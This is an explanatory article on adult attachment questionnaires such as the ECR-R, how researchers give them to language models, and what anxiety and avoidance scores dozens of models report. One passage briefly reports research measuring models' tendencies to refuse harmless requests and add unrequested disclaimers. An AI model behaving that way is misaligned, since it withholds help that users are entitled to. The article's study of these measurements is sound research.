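# Attachment and relationship scales given to language models: what the answers show about models' attitudes to people

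## What do attachment and relationship scales measure in people?

Attachment and relationship scales are short questionnaires that psychologists wrote to measure how a person relates to partners, relatives, friends and people in general. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about closeness, trust and fear of rejection, and their score is the average of those ratings. In recent years researchers have also given the scales to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have reported that one model was classified as "secure" and another as "preoccupied". Both terms come from attachment theory, which began as an account of infants, and their meaning for a model depends on what they mean for a person.

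### From infants to adult partners

John Bowlby (1907–1990), a British psychoanalyst, wanted to explain why infants separated from their parents cry, cling and search. He noticed that the young of many other mammals do the same, and argued that natural selection had favoured infants who stayed close to a protective adult. Other psychoanalysts saw the behaviour as an immature defence against emotional pain. The psychologist R. Chris Fraley, in the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, describes the proposed mechanism as a control loop in which the child keeps track of whether the caregiver is near, accessible and attentive. A child who finds that the caregiver is all three feels secure enough to explore and play. Otherwise, the child grows anxious and looks, calls or follows until the closeness returns or, after a long separation, gives up in despair.

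Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth developed a way to measure attachment, called the strange situation. A parent leaves a twelve-month-old in a laboratory room and then returns, and observers classify the child based only on its behaviour. About 60% of children get upset, go to the returning parent and calm down easily; Ainsworth called them secure. Another 20% or fewer become extremely distressed and seem both to want comfort and to resist it when the parent returns (the anxious-resistant pattern). About 20% appear hardly bothered and avoid the returning parent (the avoidant pattern).

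In 1987, Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended attachment theory to adults. They argued that romantic partners are attachment figures too, since each feels safe when the other is near and responsive, and insecure when the other is out of reach. To test this, they gave adults three short paragraphs, one for each of Ainsworth's patterns, and asked which fitted best. About 60% chose the secure paragraph and about 20% chose each of the others, similar to the proportions found in infants. The match is less impressive than it looks because, as Fraley concedes, a form with three paragraphs more or less assumes the three groups it is supposed to find. Even so, much of the field has since relied on self-report, meaning what respondents say about themselves.

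Bowlby linked childhood to adult relationships through the working model, a set of expectations about relationships that a child builds up from experience and carries into new ones. In *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research*, Mikulincer and Shaver describe the secure version as a sense that one deserves to be loved and respected, and that others will help in times of need. These expectations can change after infancy. Fraley's University of Illinois overview puts the stability of a person's attachment to his or her parents at a correlation of about .25 to .39 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The only study Fraley knew of that followed infants for twenty years, which was unpublished, found a correlation of .17 between security at age one and security with a romantic partner. An adult's questionnaire score therefore mainly describes present expectations and is a poor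 record of childhood. A respondent that never had a childhood, such as a language model, could still give answers that describe its expectations, but Bowlby's theory offers no reason to think that an attachment system produces those answers.

### Two dimensions, four labels

In *Attachment styles among young adults* (1991), Kim Bartholomew and Leonard Horowitz classified adults by the two parts of the working model, a positive or negative image of oneself and a positive or negative image of others. The combinations give four attachment styles instead of the earlier three. The main change was to separate avoidant people who keep their distance because they feel fine alone from those who want closeness but expect it to hurt.

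A few years later, Kelly Brennan, Catherine Clark and Shaver collected a large number of statements about relationships and used statistics to find which ones people tend to endorse together. Two dimensions accounted for the patterns. Attachment anxiety is worry about being rejected, neglected or abandoned by someone close. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness, dependence and emotional disclosure. The four styles fit onto these two dimensions as follows.

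| Style | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance | Image of self | Image of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | low | low | positive | positive |
| Preoccupied | high | low | negative | positive |
| Dismissing | low | high | positive | negative |
| Fearful | high | high | negative | negative |

This scheme has no separate questions for security. Respondents count as secure if they report little worry and little discomfort.

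### The ECR-R and its scores

The questionnaire that most often stands behind these labels is the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised, or ECR-R. Fraley, Waller and Brennan (2000), in *The Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Questionnaire*, chose 36 items, 18 for anxiety and 18 for avoidance. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with their intimate relationships in general in mind. One anxiety item is about fearing the loss of a partner's love. One avoidance item is about preferring to keep one's deeper feelings from a partner. Some items run the other way: a person who agrees that he or she seldom worries about a partner leaving is reporting low anxiety. The scorer flips the answers to these reverse-keyed items by subtracting them from 8, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then averages each set of 18. (Far more of them sit in the avoidance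 half than in the anxiety half.)

In *Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire*, Fraley describes an invented respondent, Chris, who averages 2.33 for anxiety and 2.17 for avoidance, and calls him "relatively secure". For comparison, Fraley's laboratory collected answers online from more than 17,000 people, with an average age of 27 and almost three quarters of them women. Their mean was 3.56 for anxiety and 2.92 for avoidance, with standard deviations of 1.12 and 1.19, so Chris is about one standard deviation below average on anxiety and a little over half of one below on avoidance. Married people reported less anxiety than single people (3.26 against 3.64), while men and women hardly differed. Fraley advises treating these norms cautiously because they come from internet volunteers in the early 2000s. They are still a better basis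 for comparison than the scale's midpoint of 4, because the average person scores below it on both dimensions.

The attachment style assigned to a person depends on where the line between low and high scores is drawn. Someone who scores 3.8 for anxiety and 2.5 for avoidance is secure if the scale's midpoint is used, but preoccupied if the online sample's averages are used. Fraley holds that there is no natural or correct way to sort people into the four styles, and strongly recommends against doing it in research.

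His reason is partly empirical. Taxometric analysis is a family of statistical methods for telling whether people differ in kind, as in blood group, or in degree, as in height. *Categorical or Dimensional Measures of Attachment?*, by Raby, Fraley and Roisman, reviews such analyses of infants in the strange situation, adults in interviews and adults filling in questionnaires. In all three, the differences look like differences of degree. If so, splitting a continuous score into two categories throws information away. A cut between 3.5 and 3.6 treats those scores as opposites but treats 1.2 and 3.5 as the same. This lowers statistical power and can produce false findings as well as hide real ones. Raby and colleagues acknowledge Ainsworth's case for categories, which is that they preserve whole patterns of behaviour that can get lost among numbers. This supports using labels to describe people,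 as Fraley himself does with Chris.

A second weakness of the ECR-R is that, although both sets of items are very consistent internally, with a reliability of about .90 or higher, they distinguish less precisely among secure people, who score low on both dimensions, than among insecure people. Two respondents near the bottom of both scales may differ in ways that the ECR-R can barely detect. Fraley attributes this to the pool of statements from which he and his colleagues had to choose.

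### The same person with different people

The scales described so far treat attachment as a general trait. *The Experiences in Close Relationships-Relationship Structures Questionnaire*, by Fraley, Heffernan and colleagues, starts from evidence that people hold distinct working models in different relationships, and introduces a measure of these differences, the ECR-RS. The ECR-RS has nine items, six for avoidance and three for anxiety, and respondents answer all nine separately about their mother, father, romantic partner and best friend. The items are the same each time except for the referent, which is the person or group that an item is about.

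People's attachment scores depend considerably on which relationship they are asked about. When Fraley compared people's attachment to a parent with their attachment to a current partner, the correlations ran from about .20 to .50. Someone can confide in a friend but stay distant from their father, and a single overall score would hide that difference. Scores for parents are also more stable than scores for romantic partners. Fraley, in *Relationship Structures (ECR-RS) Questionnaire*, gives correlations over thirty days of about .80 for parents and .65 for partners, in a sample that included people who broke up during the month.

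The instructions cover respondents who don't have the parent or partner the items are about. Fraley's laboratory first asks whether the respondent's mother and father are alive, and lets the respondent skip the items about a parent who has died. People without a partner answer about a former one, and those who have never had one imagine what the relationship would be like. In 2014 the laboratory added a version with items about "others" and "people" rather than a particular person. Answers about a remembered partner, an imagined partner and people in general are different kinds of evidence, even when the scores match. Researchers who adapt the items for a language model have to choose among similar options.

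### Other instruments

The Relationship Questionnaire is much shorter, with four paragraphs that each describe one style. Respondents choose the paragraph that fits them best, then rate all four from 1 to 7. The scorer uses these ratings to calculate the two images in Bartholomew and Horowitz's scheme. For the image of self, the scorer adds the secure and dismissing ratings and subtracts the preoccupied and fearful ones. For the image of others, the scorer adds the secure and preoccupied ratings and subtracts the dismissing and fearful ones. In *Validation of the Relationships Questionnaire (RQ)*, Wongpakaran, DeMaranville and Wongpakaran (2021) gave it to 168 psychiatric patients in Thailand and found that 26 of them (15.5%) picked a paragraph other than the one they rated highest. These patients were in distress, and the figure may well be lower in other groups. Still, a forced choice gives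 everyone a label, including people whom none of the labels fits.

Other instruments measure concepts related to attachment but not attachment itself. Scales of perceived partner responsiveness measure how much a person feels that a partner understands, values and cares for them. One item of the ECR-R, on whether one's partner understands one's needs, is similar. The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale is a single question with pictures of seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost merged. The respondent picks the pair that looks most like the relationship.

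The interpersonal circumplex maps how people behave towards others on two axes, one from cold to warm and the other from submissive to dominant. A domineering person sits at the dominant end, an intrusive person between dominant and warm, and a socially inhibited person between submissive and cold. The circumplex describes a person's manner, whereas attachment scales measure what the person fears and avoids. Someone with a warm manner can still privately worry a lot about rejection.

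### How far the scores can be trusted

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. A reliable scale can still be invalid, because it can produce the same wrong score every time. The most direct way to test validity is to compare the score with something other than another questionnaire.

Some of the best evidence that attachment scores relate to behaviour comes from Fraley and Shaver, who watched couples at an airport in the 1990s. Couples about to part showed more clinging, comforting and similar behaviour than couples travelling together, and highly avoidant people showed much less of it than others. In other studies covered by the University of Illinois overview, secure adults were more likely than insecure ones to seek support from a partner when distressed, and more likely to give it. Stress seems to link these findings. Overall et al. (2022) conclude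 from their review that insecurity goes with poorer relationships mainly because of how insecure people feel and act in stressful situations, when they need to depend on a partner more. The scores may predict rather little when people are not under stress.

For *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 168 young adults complete a 12-item version of the scale and analysed 19,930 of their short messages to ChatGPT. People higher in attachment anxiety used more emotional words, more words referring to themselves and more language about the future. Their messages were mostly requests for homework help or information, so attachment anxiety was associated with word choice even when the topic had little to do with relationships. The paper also illustrates a problem with sorting people into attachment styles. Wang and colleagues split their sample at the median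 of each dimension and classified 27.4% as secure, less than half the share that Hazan and Shaver reported. A median split puts half the sample on the "high" side of each dimension whatever the scores are, so the percentage is very weak evidence of how secure these young adults were.

Correlations between questionnaires are easier to obtain but are weaker evidence. Among the Thai patients, attachment anxiety correlated at .53 with depression and .39 with being overly accommodating. Avoidance correlated at only .16 with depression, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The same people described themselves on all the questionnaires, so any habit of answering that carries over from one to another will raise the correlations.

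Psychologists call two such habits acquiescence and social desirability. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Scales include reverse-keyed items partly to counter it. If a scale has about as many reverse-keyed items as regular ones, the answers of someone who agrees with everything cancel out. Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that looks good. Reverse keying doesn't counter it, because a respondent who wants to look well adjusted will disagree with the worried statements and agree with the confident ones. On the ECR-R, the answer that looks good is nearly always the one that counts as secure.

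A low score can also be sincere but a poor guide to whether a subject affects someone. In a 1997 experiment by Fraley and Shaver, adults talked about losing their partner while instruments recorded their skin conductance, a measure of arousal. Dismissing people, who by definition report little anxiety, were as aroused as everyone else. When the experimenters told them to suppress their thoughts and feelings, they lowered their arousal better than fearful people did. The dismissing people's answers were probably honest about how they cope.

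The strongest reason for caution about attachment questionnaires is that their results barely correlate with those of the Adult Attachment Interview, which comes from a rival research tradition and does not rely on self-description. An interviewer asks adults about their childhood with their parents, and trained coders score how they talk. The coders look for people who idealise their parents while claiming to remember little, and for people who become upset or confused as they speak. Shaver (2000), in *The adult attachment interview and self reports of romantic attachment*, contrasts this with the typical questionnaire, in which respondents classify or rate their own feelings and behaviour in romantic relationships. Glenn Roisman and colleagues, in *The Adult Attachment Interview and self-reports of attachment style* (2007), pooled results for 961 people and found a mean correlation of .09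 between the two measures, or less than 1% of shared variation.

The questionnaires still have some value. In a further study of 50 engaged couples, Roisman's group found that the interview and the questionnaire predicted somewhat different aspects of how the couples functioned, in line with theory. But the two instruments measure largely separate things under the name "attachment security". The questionnaire records what people say about their relationships, while the interview assesses how they speak about them. A self-report score therefore needs its own evidence for each use, and evidence from humans does not automatically apply to a different kind of respondent.

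### When the respondent is a language model

A language model learns to describe itself through a process that no human respondent goes through. It is first trained to predict text, including text in which anxious, aloof and contented people describe themselves, and it can continue any of these descriptions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with a characteristic manner. The developer trains it on example conversations and on judgements, by people or other models, about which of several answers is better, often using a written description of the character the developer wants. Some of the conversations are about the model itself, such as whether it has feelings, whether it minds criticism and how it regards the people it talks to. When such a model reports that it is at ease with people, it may be giving a description that its developers rewarded. The description could still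 be accurate if the same training also produced a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across conversations and settings, but the questionnaire answer alone cannot show whether it did.

Psychologists also use similarly named attachment scales to study what people feel about AI. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio built the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), on which people rate their own anxiety and avoidance towards AI. People high in anxiety want emotional reassurance from the AI and fear that its responses will fall short, while people high in avoidance prefer to keep an emotional distance. According to Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025), nearly 75% of Yang and Oshio's participants turned to AI for advice and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence. The university adds that these findings do not show that people form genuine attachments to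 AI. EHARS scores describe the people who answer the scale, and only a scale that the model itself answers about a user or people in general can bear on the model's attitude to people.

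## How is a relationship scale given to a language model?

To give a language model a relationship scale, researchers choose the scale, decide whom its items are about, write a prompt and restrict the replies to numbers that a program can read. They usually repeat the run several times. They then score the answers as they would a person's. They flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, average each dimension and, if they want a label, compare the averages with a cut-off. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, researchers commonly keep the original items and only reformat them as prompts. A model given the ECR-R in this way rates statements about a romantic partner it does not have.

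### Two ways of presenting the ECR-R

In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five models, including GPT-4, a set of thirteen psychological scales called PsychoBench, which includes the ECR-R. In the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's words, they described the model as a helpful assistant that could reply only with numbers. The user message contained the scale's instructions, the meaning of each number and all the statements in shuffled order. The model returned a list of statement numbers and scores. Limiting replies to numbers made them easier to process and gave models less room to decline questions about personal opinions and experiences.

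Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, gave the ECR-R to 32 newer models, one item at a time. They asked for a one-sentence reason followed by a score, and their program repeated the request when a reply broke this format.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the prompt | helpful assistant | participant in a psychological experiment |
| Items per prompt | the whole scale | one |
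| Item order | shuffled | fixed |
| Reply | numbers only | a short reason, then a number |
| Runs per model | ten | ten |
| Temperature | 0 (0.01 for LLaMA-2) | 0 for 24 models, 1 for 8 |
| Result | means, for comparison with 388 people | means and one of four attachment styles |

When the whole scale is in one prompt, a model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones, and the answers may agree with one another partly for that reason. Zhou and colleagues presented items one at a time to get more independent judgements, but the answers may then not describe the same relationship. A person who has never had a partner can imagine one relationship and fill in the whole form about it, whereas a model that receives 36 separate prompts may base each answer on a different partner. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*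 that the wording of established items contains cues from which models can recognise what an item measures, so presenting items separately doesn't hide the subject of the test.

Fraley and colleagues advise researchers to randomise the order of the ECR-R's items, which Huang and colleagues did. The fixed order in the later study probably matters little, because a model that sees one item at a time cannot be influenced by the other items. The direction of the answer options is a bigger concern. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports a test of this with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has four numbered options per question. When the options were reversed and the answers converted back to the usual scale, the depression scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, while those of Qwen rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues used the same option descriptions throughout, so the direction of the options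 could have affected their scores.

Asking a model to explain its rating before giving it changes the task, because the model generates text in order and the rating has to fit the explanation already written. The explanation lets a reader check whether the model understood the item, but its wording can vary between runs, and small differences may change the score.

Zhou and colleagues also changed what the ratings mean. People taking the ECR-R rate how much they agree with each statement, but the model was asked to rate how consistent each statement is with its typical way of responding to people. It was also told not to judge by frequency words alone. Several anxiety items depend on such words. For example, a person who worries now and then can honestly disagree with "I often worry that my partner doesn't really love me." A model that gives less weight to "often" could agree more readily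 and so get a higher anxiety score.

### Why ten runs can mean different things

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, the model picks the most likely continuation, so the same prompt should produce nearly the same reply every time. Huang and colleagues probably reshuffled the statements for each run, in which case the spread of their scores mostly shows how much the order matters. Zhou and colleagues kept the prompts identical, so the runs for their 24 models at temperature zero mostly show how repeatable the system is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's anxiety score still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The other eight models ran at temperature 1, where chance plays a larger part, because their interfaces did not accept zero.

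Temperature zero can also hide how divided a model's answers are. Suppose a model would give a 2 with a probability of 51% and a 6 with a probability of 49%. At temperature zero it answers 2 in all ten runs, although its average answer is close to 4. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) put each item to the models 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a fresh conversation. For seven of the models, the probability of each possible answer was also available, and the average over 30 runs had a correlation of .999 with the average calculated from those probabilities. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 therefore gives a fuller picture of a model's answers to one prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered a different prompt.

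### What the prompt makes of the model

The prompts in Zhou and colleagues' appendix address the model as if it were a human volunteer. They instruct it to answer according to how it typically feels or reacts or, if it has no romantic experience, how it thinks it would feel in a romantic relationship. One line reads, "Never mention being an AI or lacking emotions." Another instructs the model to respond in its ordinary way, without role-playing.

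These instructions are hard to follow all at once. A model that has no partner, and may not say so, has to answer as somebody who has or could have one. This is close to a persona prompt, although the instructions rule out role-play. Zhou and colleagues explain that they wanted to reduce refusals and get scorable choices in a hypothetical relationship, and that the wording is not a claim that models have human emotional experience. The wording is reasonable for their purpose, because they went on to have the models talk as friends and romantic partners, but it is poorly suited to finding out how a model regards the people it actually talks to.

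The ban on mentioning AI may also be unnecessary. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 47 questionnaires, including the ECR-R, under three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. In the human-simulation prompt, they asked for a typical human's answer. In the third, they asked the model to answer as itself, using its "functional analog" to the human experience in the question, meaning whatever in its own workings corresponds to that experience. They added that a hedged answer would be more useful than a refusal.

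Across the whole set of questionnaires, 7.1% of replies under the neutral prompt contained no usable number, compared with 3.1% when the models simulated a human and 3.3% when they answered as language models. On the ECR-R, an attachment scale, only 39 of the 50 models answered every item under the neutral prompt. If researchers drop the other 11, their averages describe only the models that most readily answer questions about romance. Refusing to rate a fear of losing a partner's love may also be the most accurate answer a model can give.

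### The partner a model does not have

A model can interpret the ECR-R in at least three ways. It can answer as an imagined person with a love life, so that a score of 2 for worry describes a fictional character. It can answer as an assistant and treat the user as the nearest thing to a partner, so that the 2 describes how the model presents its dealings with users. Or it can take the items to be about people in general, so that the 2 expresses something more like trust. The score doesn't show which interpretation the model used. Huang and colleagues' prompt leaves all three open, because it describes an assistant and then gives statements about partners.

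The ECR-RS is a good precedent for changing the referent. This works for people because a mother, a friend and a partner have a lot in common. The respondent remembers them, expects to see them again and can turn to any of them for help. A chatbot's relationship with a user may have none of these features.

The table uses two of the ECR-R's items as examples, with X standing for the referent. The first measures anxiety. The second measures avoidance and is reverse-keyed, so agreeing with it lowers the avoidance score.

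| Referent | What agreement with "I often worry that X will not want to stay with me" would mean | What agreement with "I usually discuss my problems and concerns with X" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A partner | Fear of a break-up in an imagined relationship | Confiding in an imagined partner |
| The current user | Concern that this person will end the chat or not come back | Bringing the model's own troubles into a conversation about the user's |
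| Users in general | Concern that people will stop using the model | A habit of confiding in users, which the model may have no record of |
| The public | Concern about losing public acceptance, at most, since most people were never "with" the model | Speaking openly to people with whom the model has no contact |

Replacing "partner" with "user" in the anxiety item changes what "stay" means. Someone who gets a recipe and closes the chat has not rejected the model, and the chat has gone well. A low score on the item may therefore reflect correct information about what assistants are for. If the item refers to users in general, it starts to resemble a question about whether the product will keep its users.

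The avoidance item causes the opposite problem. A model that says it doesn't bring its own problems to users gets a high avoidance score for that item. Such an answer would suggest distance in a marriage, but it is ordinary professional behaviour in an assistant, as it would be in a doctor. Another avoidance item, "I talk things over with my partner", is true of almost any chatbot if "partner" is changed to "user", and agreeing with it lowers the score. The assistant's role therefore raises the avoidance score on some items and lowers it on others, whatever the model's attitude to people.

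Some items stop making sense when the respondent is a language model. Fear of abandonment requires someone who was there before and could leave, and a respondent who is still there afterwards to notice. Some chatbots keep notes from earlier chats, but a model without such a memory starts each conversation with no trace of the last one, and when the user leaves, it produces no more text. The item about a partner becoming interested in someone else while out of sight fails for the same reason, and so does the one about scaring people away by wanting to be close, which depends on the respondent having a history. But the item about not measuring up to other people never mentions a partner, so it still makes sense whoever takes the partner's place in the scale.

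The scoring rule has no option for "does not apply", which affects the anxiety and avoidance scores differently. A model that took every statement literally and denied having any of the feelings or habits described would give a 1 on 34 of the 36 items and a 7 on the other two, which are themselves denials of worry. Its anxiety score would be 1, the lowest possible. Its avoidance score would be 5, because twelve of the eighteen avoidance items describe openness and reliance on a partner, and scoring turns each 1 on those items into a 7. The model would be classified as "dismissing", although it had said only that the questions do not apply to it. None of Zhou and colleagues' 32 models was classified as dismissing without a persona prompt, so they were probably not answering this literally.

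Contreras avoided some of these difficulties by writing 300 new items for models. The items describe observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings ("I feel"), and they cover known model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Even for the model that refused most, fewer than 0.1% of the requests ended in a refusal. A relationship scale in this style might include an item about whether the model tends to seek reassurance that an answer was good enough. Such an item makes sense for a system without a partner or a memory, but it measures something narrower than attachment anxiety, which is about the worry behind the reassurance-seeking.

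Even after items are reworded, the results can still depend on their format. Contreras also wrote scenario items, in which the model chooses among four courses of action, meant to cover the same tendencies as the direct statements. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

### Scoring six answers by hand

Once the answers are in, the arithmetic is simple. The following example uses six ECR-R items, in shortened form, with invented answers.

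| Item | Dimension | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often worries that the partner will not want to stay | anxiety | 3 | 3 |
| Worries about not measuring up to other people | anxiety | 4 | 4 |
| Rarely worries about the partner leaving (reverse-keyed) | anxiety | 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Prefers not to show deep feelings | avoidance | 3 | 3 |
| Prefers not to be too close | avoidance | 2 | 2 |
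| Usually discusses problems with the partner (reverse-keyed) | avoidance | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The anxiety score is (3 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4.33 and the avoidance score is (3 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.33. Zhou and colleagues count a score of 4 or below as low and a higher score as high, so this respondent has high anxiety and low avoidance and is labeled "preoccupied". If the two reverse-keyed answers were not flipped, the scores would be 3.00 and 3.67 and the label would be "secure". With correct scoring, the label would also be "secure" if the answer to the first item were 2 instead of 3, because the anxiety score would then be exactly 4.

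In Zhou and colleagues' study, each score averages 180 answers (18 items over ten runs), so a single answer hardly affects it, but the attachment label can still change from run to run. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite both averaged about 4.0 for anxiety and are listed as secure. When each run is scored separately, GPT-5.2 is preoccupied in seven of the ten runs and the Doubao model in six. A few lower-scoring runs pulled their overall averages down to the secure side of the cutoff.

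A model that answered 4 to every item would also count as secure under the cut-off. It would score 4 on both dimensions, since reverse-scored items stay at 4 (8 − 4 = 4). Those scores are above the averages in Fraley's online sample on both dimensions, so by that comparison the model would be fearful. For researchers who have to assign styles, Fraley suggests splitting the sample at its median, which could give a third result.

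### Why human norms stop applying

A norm describes how a particular group of people answered particular statements. If a researcher replaces "partner" with "users", the researcher has no reason to expect the averages from Fraley's online sample to apply, because the new statements may be easier or harder to agree with.

The items may also change in how well they tell respondents apart. Fraley gives each item a discrimination value for how sharply it separates people with higher anxiety from those with lower anxiety. The item about being afraid of losing a partner's love has a value of 2.79, while the item about feeling noticed by a partner only when angry has a value of 1.24. These values come from people's answers about partners. An item about users could easily lose most of its discrimination, for instance if every model disagrees with it.

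Researchers who reword a scale for people also have to test the new version. Carnegie Mellon University lists a version of an earlier ECR questionnaire, altered to cover close relationships in general, as a "modified" measure. Fraley and colleagues tested the ECR-RS as a separate instrument on a sample of over 21,000 people. To validate a version about users, researchers would have to check that its anxiety items still correlate with each other, that they remain distinct from the avoidance items, and that the scores relate to something other than another questionnaire. They would have to run these checks on models, because results from people might not apply to them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares ratings of original and reworded items from outside attachment research. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at only .54, against .99 for GPT-4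 and .80 for Llama. The models' ratings matched people's almost perfectly on the original wording but much less closely on the new wording.

Comparisons with people can mislead even when the scale keeps its original wording. The 388 people in Huang and colleagues' comparison were all in dating or marital relationships, which had lasted 32 months on average. The researchers tested whether each model's mean differed from the human mean, treating the model's ten runs as its sample. But ten runs of GPT-4 are one respondent answering ten times. Their answers tend to vary much less than those of ten people would, so even a small difference from the human average can be statistically significant.

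Another option is to compare models with each other. *MindShift* (2025) adapted the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements, and rescaled the scores against a population of language models because models' average scores differed so much from people's. Similar norms for an attachment scale could show that one model reports more worry about users than most others do. These norms would depend on which models were in the comparison group and would need updating as developers replaced those models.

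## What attachment scores do language models report?

Most language models tested so far score as comfortable with closeness and at most moderately worried about losing it. In the two main studies that used the ECR-R, every model averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4 for attachment avoidance. Anxiety scores fell on both sides of the midpoint, from 2.2 to 4.8, so a model's attachment label has depended almost entirely on its anxiety score.

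### Five models from 2023

The earlier study, by Huang and colleagues, tested models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-3.5-turbo powered ChatGPT at the time, text-davinci-003 was an older OpenAI model, and Meta made the LLaMA-2 models.

| Respondent | Anxiety | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 3.3 | 1.8 |
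| GPT-4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 388 people in relationships | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that language models are more anxious than the average person and slightly less avoidant. GPT-4 was an exception on anxiety even in their comparison, and the conclusion depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The 388 people in their comparison group were young, with an average age of under 23. Compared with Fraley's much larger online sample, which averaged 3.56 for anxiety and 2.92 for avoidance, only LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo were more anxious, and none of the five models was more avoidant.

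Meta trained the two LLaMA-2 models on the same data in the same way. The models differ in size, and their anxiety scores are 1.5 points apart, so a model's anxiety score depends on more than the text it learned from.

### Thirty-two models from 2026

The main current results come from Zhou and colleagues, who classified 26 of 32 models as secure, six as preoccupied, and none as dismissing or fearful. The table lists some of these models in order of anxiety score.

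| Model | Anxiety | Avoidance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 1.1 | secure |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | secure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 | 2.5 | secure |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | secure |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 4.1 | 1.9 | preoccupied |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 3.1 | preoccupied |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.7 | 2.4 | preoccupied |

The 32 models vary almost as much in avoidance as in anxiety. Zhou and colleagues summarise the pattern as low avoidance with marked differences in anxiety, which is right about the labels but makes the scores sound less alike than they are. Avoidance runs from 1.1 to 3.4 and anxiety from 2.2 to 4.7, with standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6. In Fraley's online sample, both standard deviations were above 1.1, so the models differ from one another about half as much as people do.

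The models are not unusually secure by human standards. They average about 3.4 for anxiety and 2.5 for avoidance, so the typical model is about as anxious as the typical person in the online sample and about a third of a standard deviation less avoidant. Zhou and colleagues' cut-off classes 26 of the 32 models as secure, but it would also class the average person as secure.

Using the online sample's averages as the cut-offs would change many of the labels. Twelve models would count as high in anxiety instead of six. Grok 4.1 Fast and two Llama models would be labelled fearful, and Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max would be labelled dismissing. There is no reason to prefer these labels, since the people in the online sample answered a differently worded question. But the finding that no model is dismissing or fearful depends on the choice of cut-off.

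Anxiety and avoidance also seem to be less closely linked in models than in people. In Fraley's sample, the two scores correlated at .40, so people who worried more about their partners also tended to keep more distance. Across the 32 models, the correlation is about .23. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the lowest score on both dimensions, it falls to about .06, so a model's avoidance score is little help in predicting its anxiety score.

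Four of the six preoccupied models date from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The other two, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, are light versions built for speed or low cost. However, anxiety does not always fall as models improve. In some families, the more capable models scored lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 2.6, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.5. But anxiety rose over three successive OpenAI releases, from 2.8 for GPT-5 to 3.8 for GPT-5.1 and 4.0 for GPT-5.2.

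The two Llama models have identical scores, 4.6 for anxiety and 3.1 for avoidance, with identical spreads. The appendix gives slightly different figures for how much their avoidance scores varied between runs (0.02 and 0.05), so one row is probably not a copy of the other. Llama 3.1 is an updated version of Llama 3 and may answer almost the same way. Either way, the two models make up a third of the preoccupied group and are hardly two independent findings.

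### How firm is the line between secure and preoccupied?

Zhou and colleagues report each score with a plus-or-minus figure, such as 4.0 ± 1.4 for GPT-5.2's anxiety score and 4.1 ± 2.0 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini's. These figures describe the spread across the 180 individual answers behind each score. They are not margins of error, so overlapping ranges don't show that most of the models are indistinguishable. The spread across runs, reported separately in the appendix, is much smaller, averaging 0.14 for each dimension.

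| Model | Anxiety | Spread across answers | Spread across runs | Preoccupied runs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 10 |

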